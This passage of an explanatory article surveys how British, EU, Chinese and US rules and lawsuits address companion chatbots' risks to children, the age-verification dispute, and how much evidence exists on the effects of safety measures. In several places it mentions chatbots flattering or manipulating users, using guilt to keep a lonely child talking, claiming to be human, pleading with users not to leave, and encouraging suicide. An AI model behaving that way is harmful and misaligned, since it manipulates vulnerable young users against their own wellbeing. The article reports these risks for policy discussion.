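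Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, which enforces the act, says it covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with each other or can produce pornography. A companion chatbot that does none of these could fall outside the act. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover encouragement of suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not most flattery or manipulation.

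The European Union's ban on exploiting children's vulnerability comes closer to regulating how companion chatbots are designed. A chatbot that used guilt to keep a lonely 12-year-old talking might violate the ban, but a regulator would have to show that the practice distorted the child's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent.

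China's draft goes furthest in regulating the relationship between user and chatbot. It would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, let guardians see summaries of a child's use and block particular characters, and have a person take over a conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. These measures would address several of the failures found in tests, but they would also give parents and companies far more insight into a teenager's private life than the American or European rules do.

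### States in court

American states can also use consumer protection laws that predate chatbots. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, alleging among other things that the company had misled families about the safety of My AI. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it had exposed children to harm while presenting its app as safe. No court has ruled that these allegations are true.

A state bringing such a suit has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest question in the families' cases. If the company goes bankrupt, most private suits against it stop, but states can usually keep enforcing the law against it. They may still recover little money, because they have to share what remains with other creditors.

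Federal policy could limit state AI laws. Common Sense Media campaigns against a December 2025 White House order that it says would prevent states from passing their own laws on children's AI safety. The order cannot repeal state laws, but it directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also proposes a national law that would override many of them, with an exemption for child safety.

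### The dispute over age checks and bans

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, wants companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a product and to design it with their safety in mind. Common Sense Media goes further. It wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work, and every user treated as a minor until proved otherwise. The case for acting first is that a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, while a study of its effects takes years, and children bear any harm in the meantime.

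The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, opposes compulsory age verification. It has proposed that parents mark a device as a child's and that apps respect this mark, so that most adults would not have to prove their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objects to the GUARD Act because it would end anonymous use for adults and cut teenagers off from useful information. Some adults have good reason not to show identification, such as a woman asking a chatbot how to leave a violent husband.

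The privacy objection is strongest against ID checks for every user and weaker against a device setting or a check that applies only to erotic roleplay. It doesn't apply to rules that protect everyone, because a company doesn't need to know anyone's age to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human or pleading with users not to leave. Adults would lose little from such rules, though some would object to characters having to break out of the story.

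Whether bans help depends on what teenagers do instead. Those who replace a companion chatbot with friends or homework probably benefit, but those who move to a service with no filters may end up worse off, and those with nobody else to talk to may lose some comfort. When Australia barred under-16s from social media, UNICEF warned that age limits alone do not keep children safe. Supporters of bans can fairly reply that rules against selling alcohol to children are useful even though some children get round them.

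### Which measures have evidence of results

Nearly all the evidence on these measures concerns what chatbots reply or whether a feature switches on. Teen instructions have reduced some bad replies in simulated conversations, and ChatGPT kept refusing sexual roleplay in tests. Neither result shows that teenagers who use the product sleep better, see more of their friends or harm themselves less.

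OpenAI's figure on break reminders is the closest thing to evidence that real teenagers changed their behaviour, but it covers only five minutes and has no comparison group. A useful study of parental alerts would have to count how often they led to help, how often they were false, and how often they made matters at home worse. The effect of Character.AI's ban will also be uncertain until researchers know what its former teenage users do now.

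Better evidence need not take decades to gather. OpenAI introduced the teen version gradually, so it could compare teenagers who received it early with similar ones who received it a few weeks later. When a law takes effect in one state but not its neighbour, researchers could make a similar comparison by asking teenagers in both states about their sleep, friendships and chatbot use, starting before the law changes.
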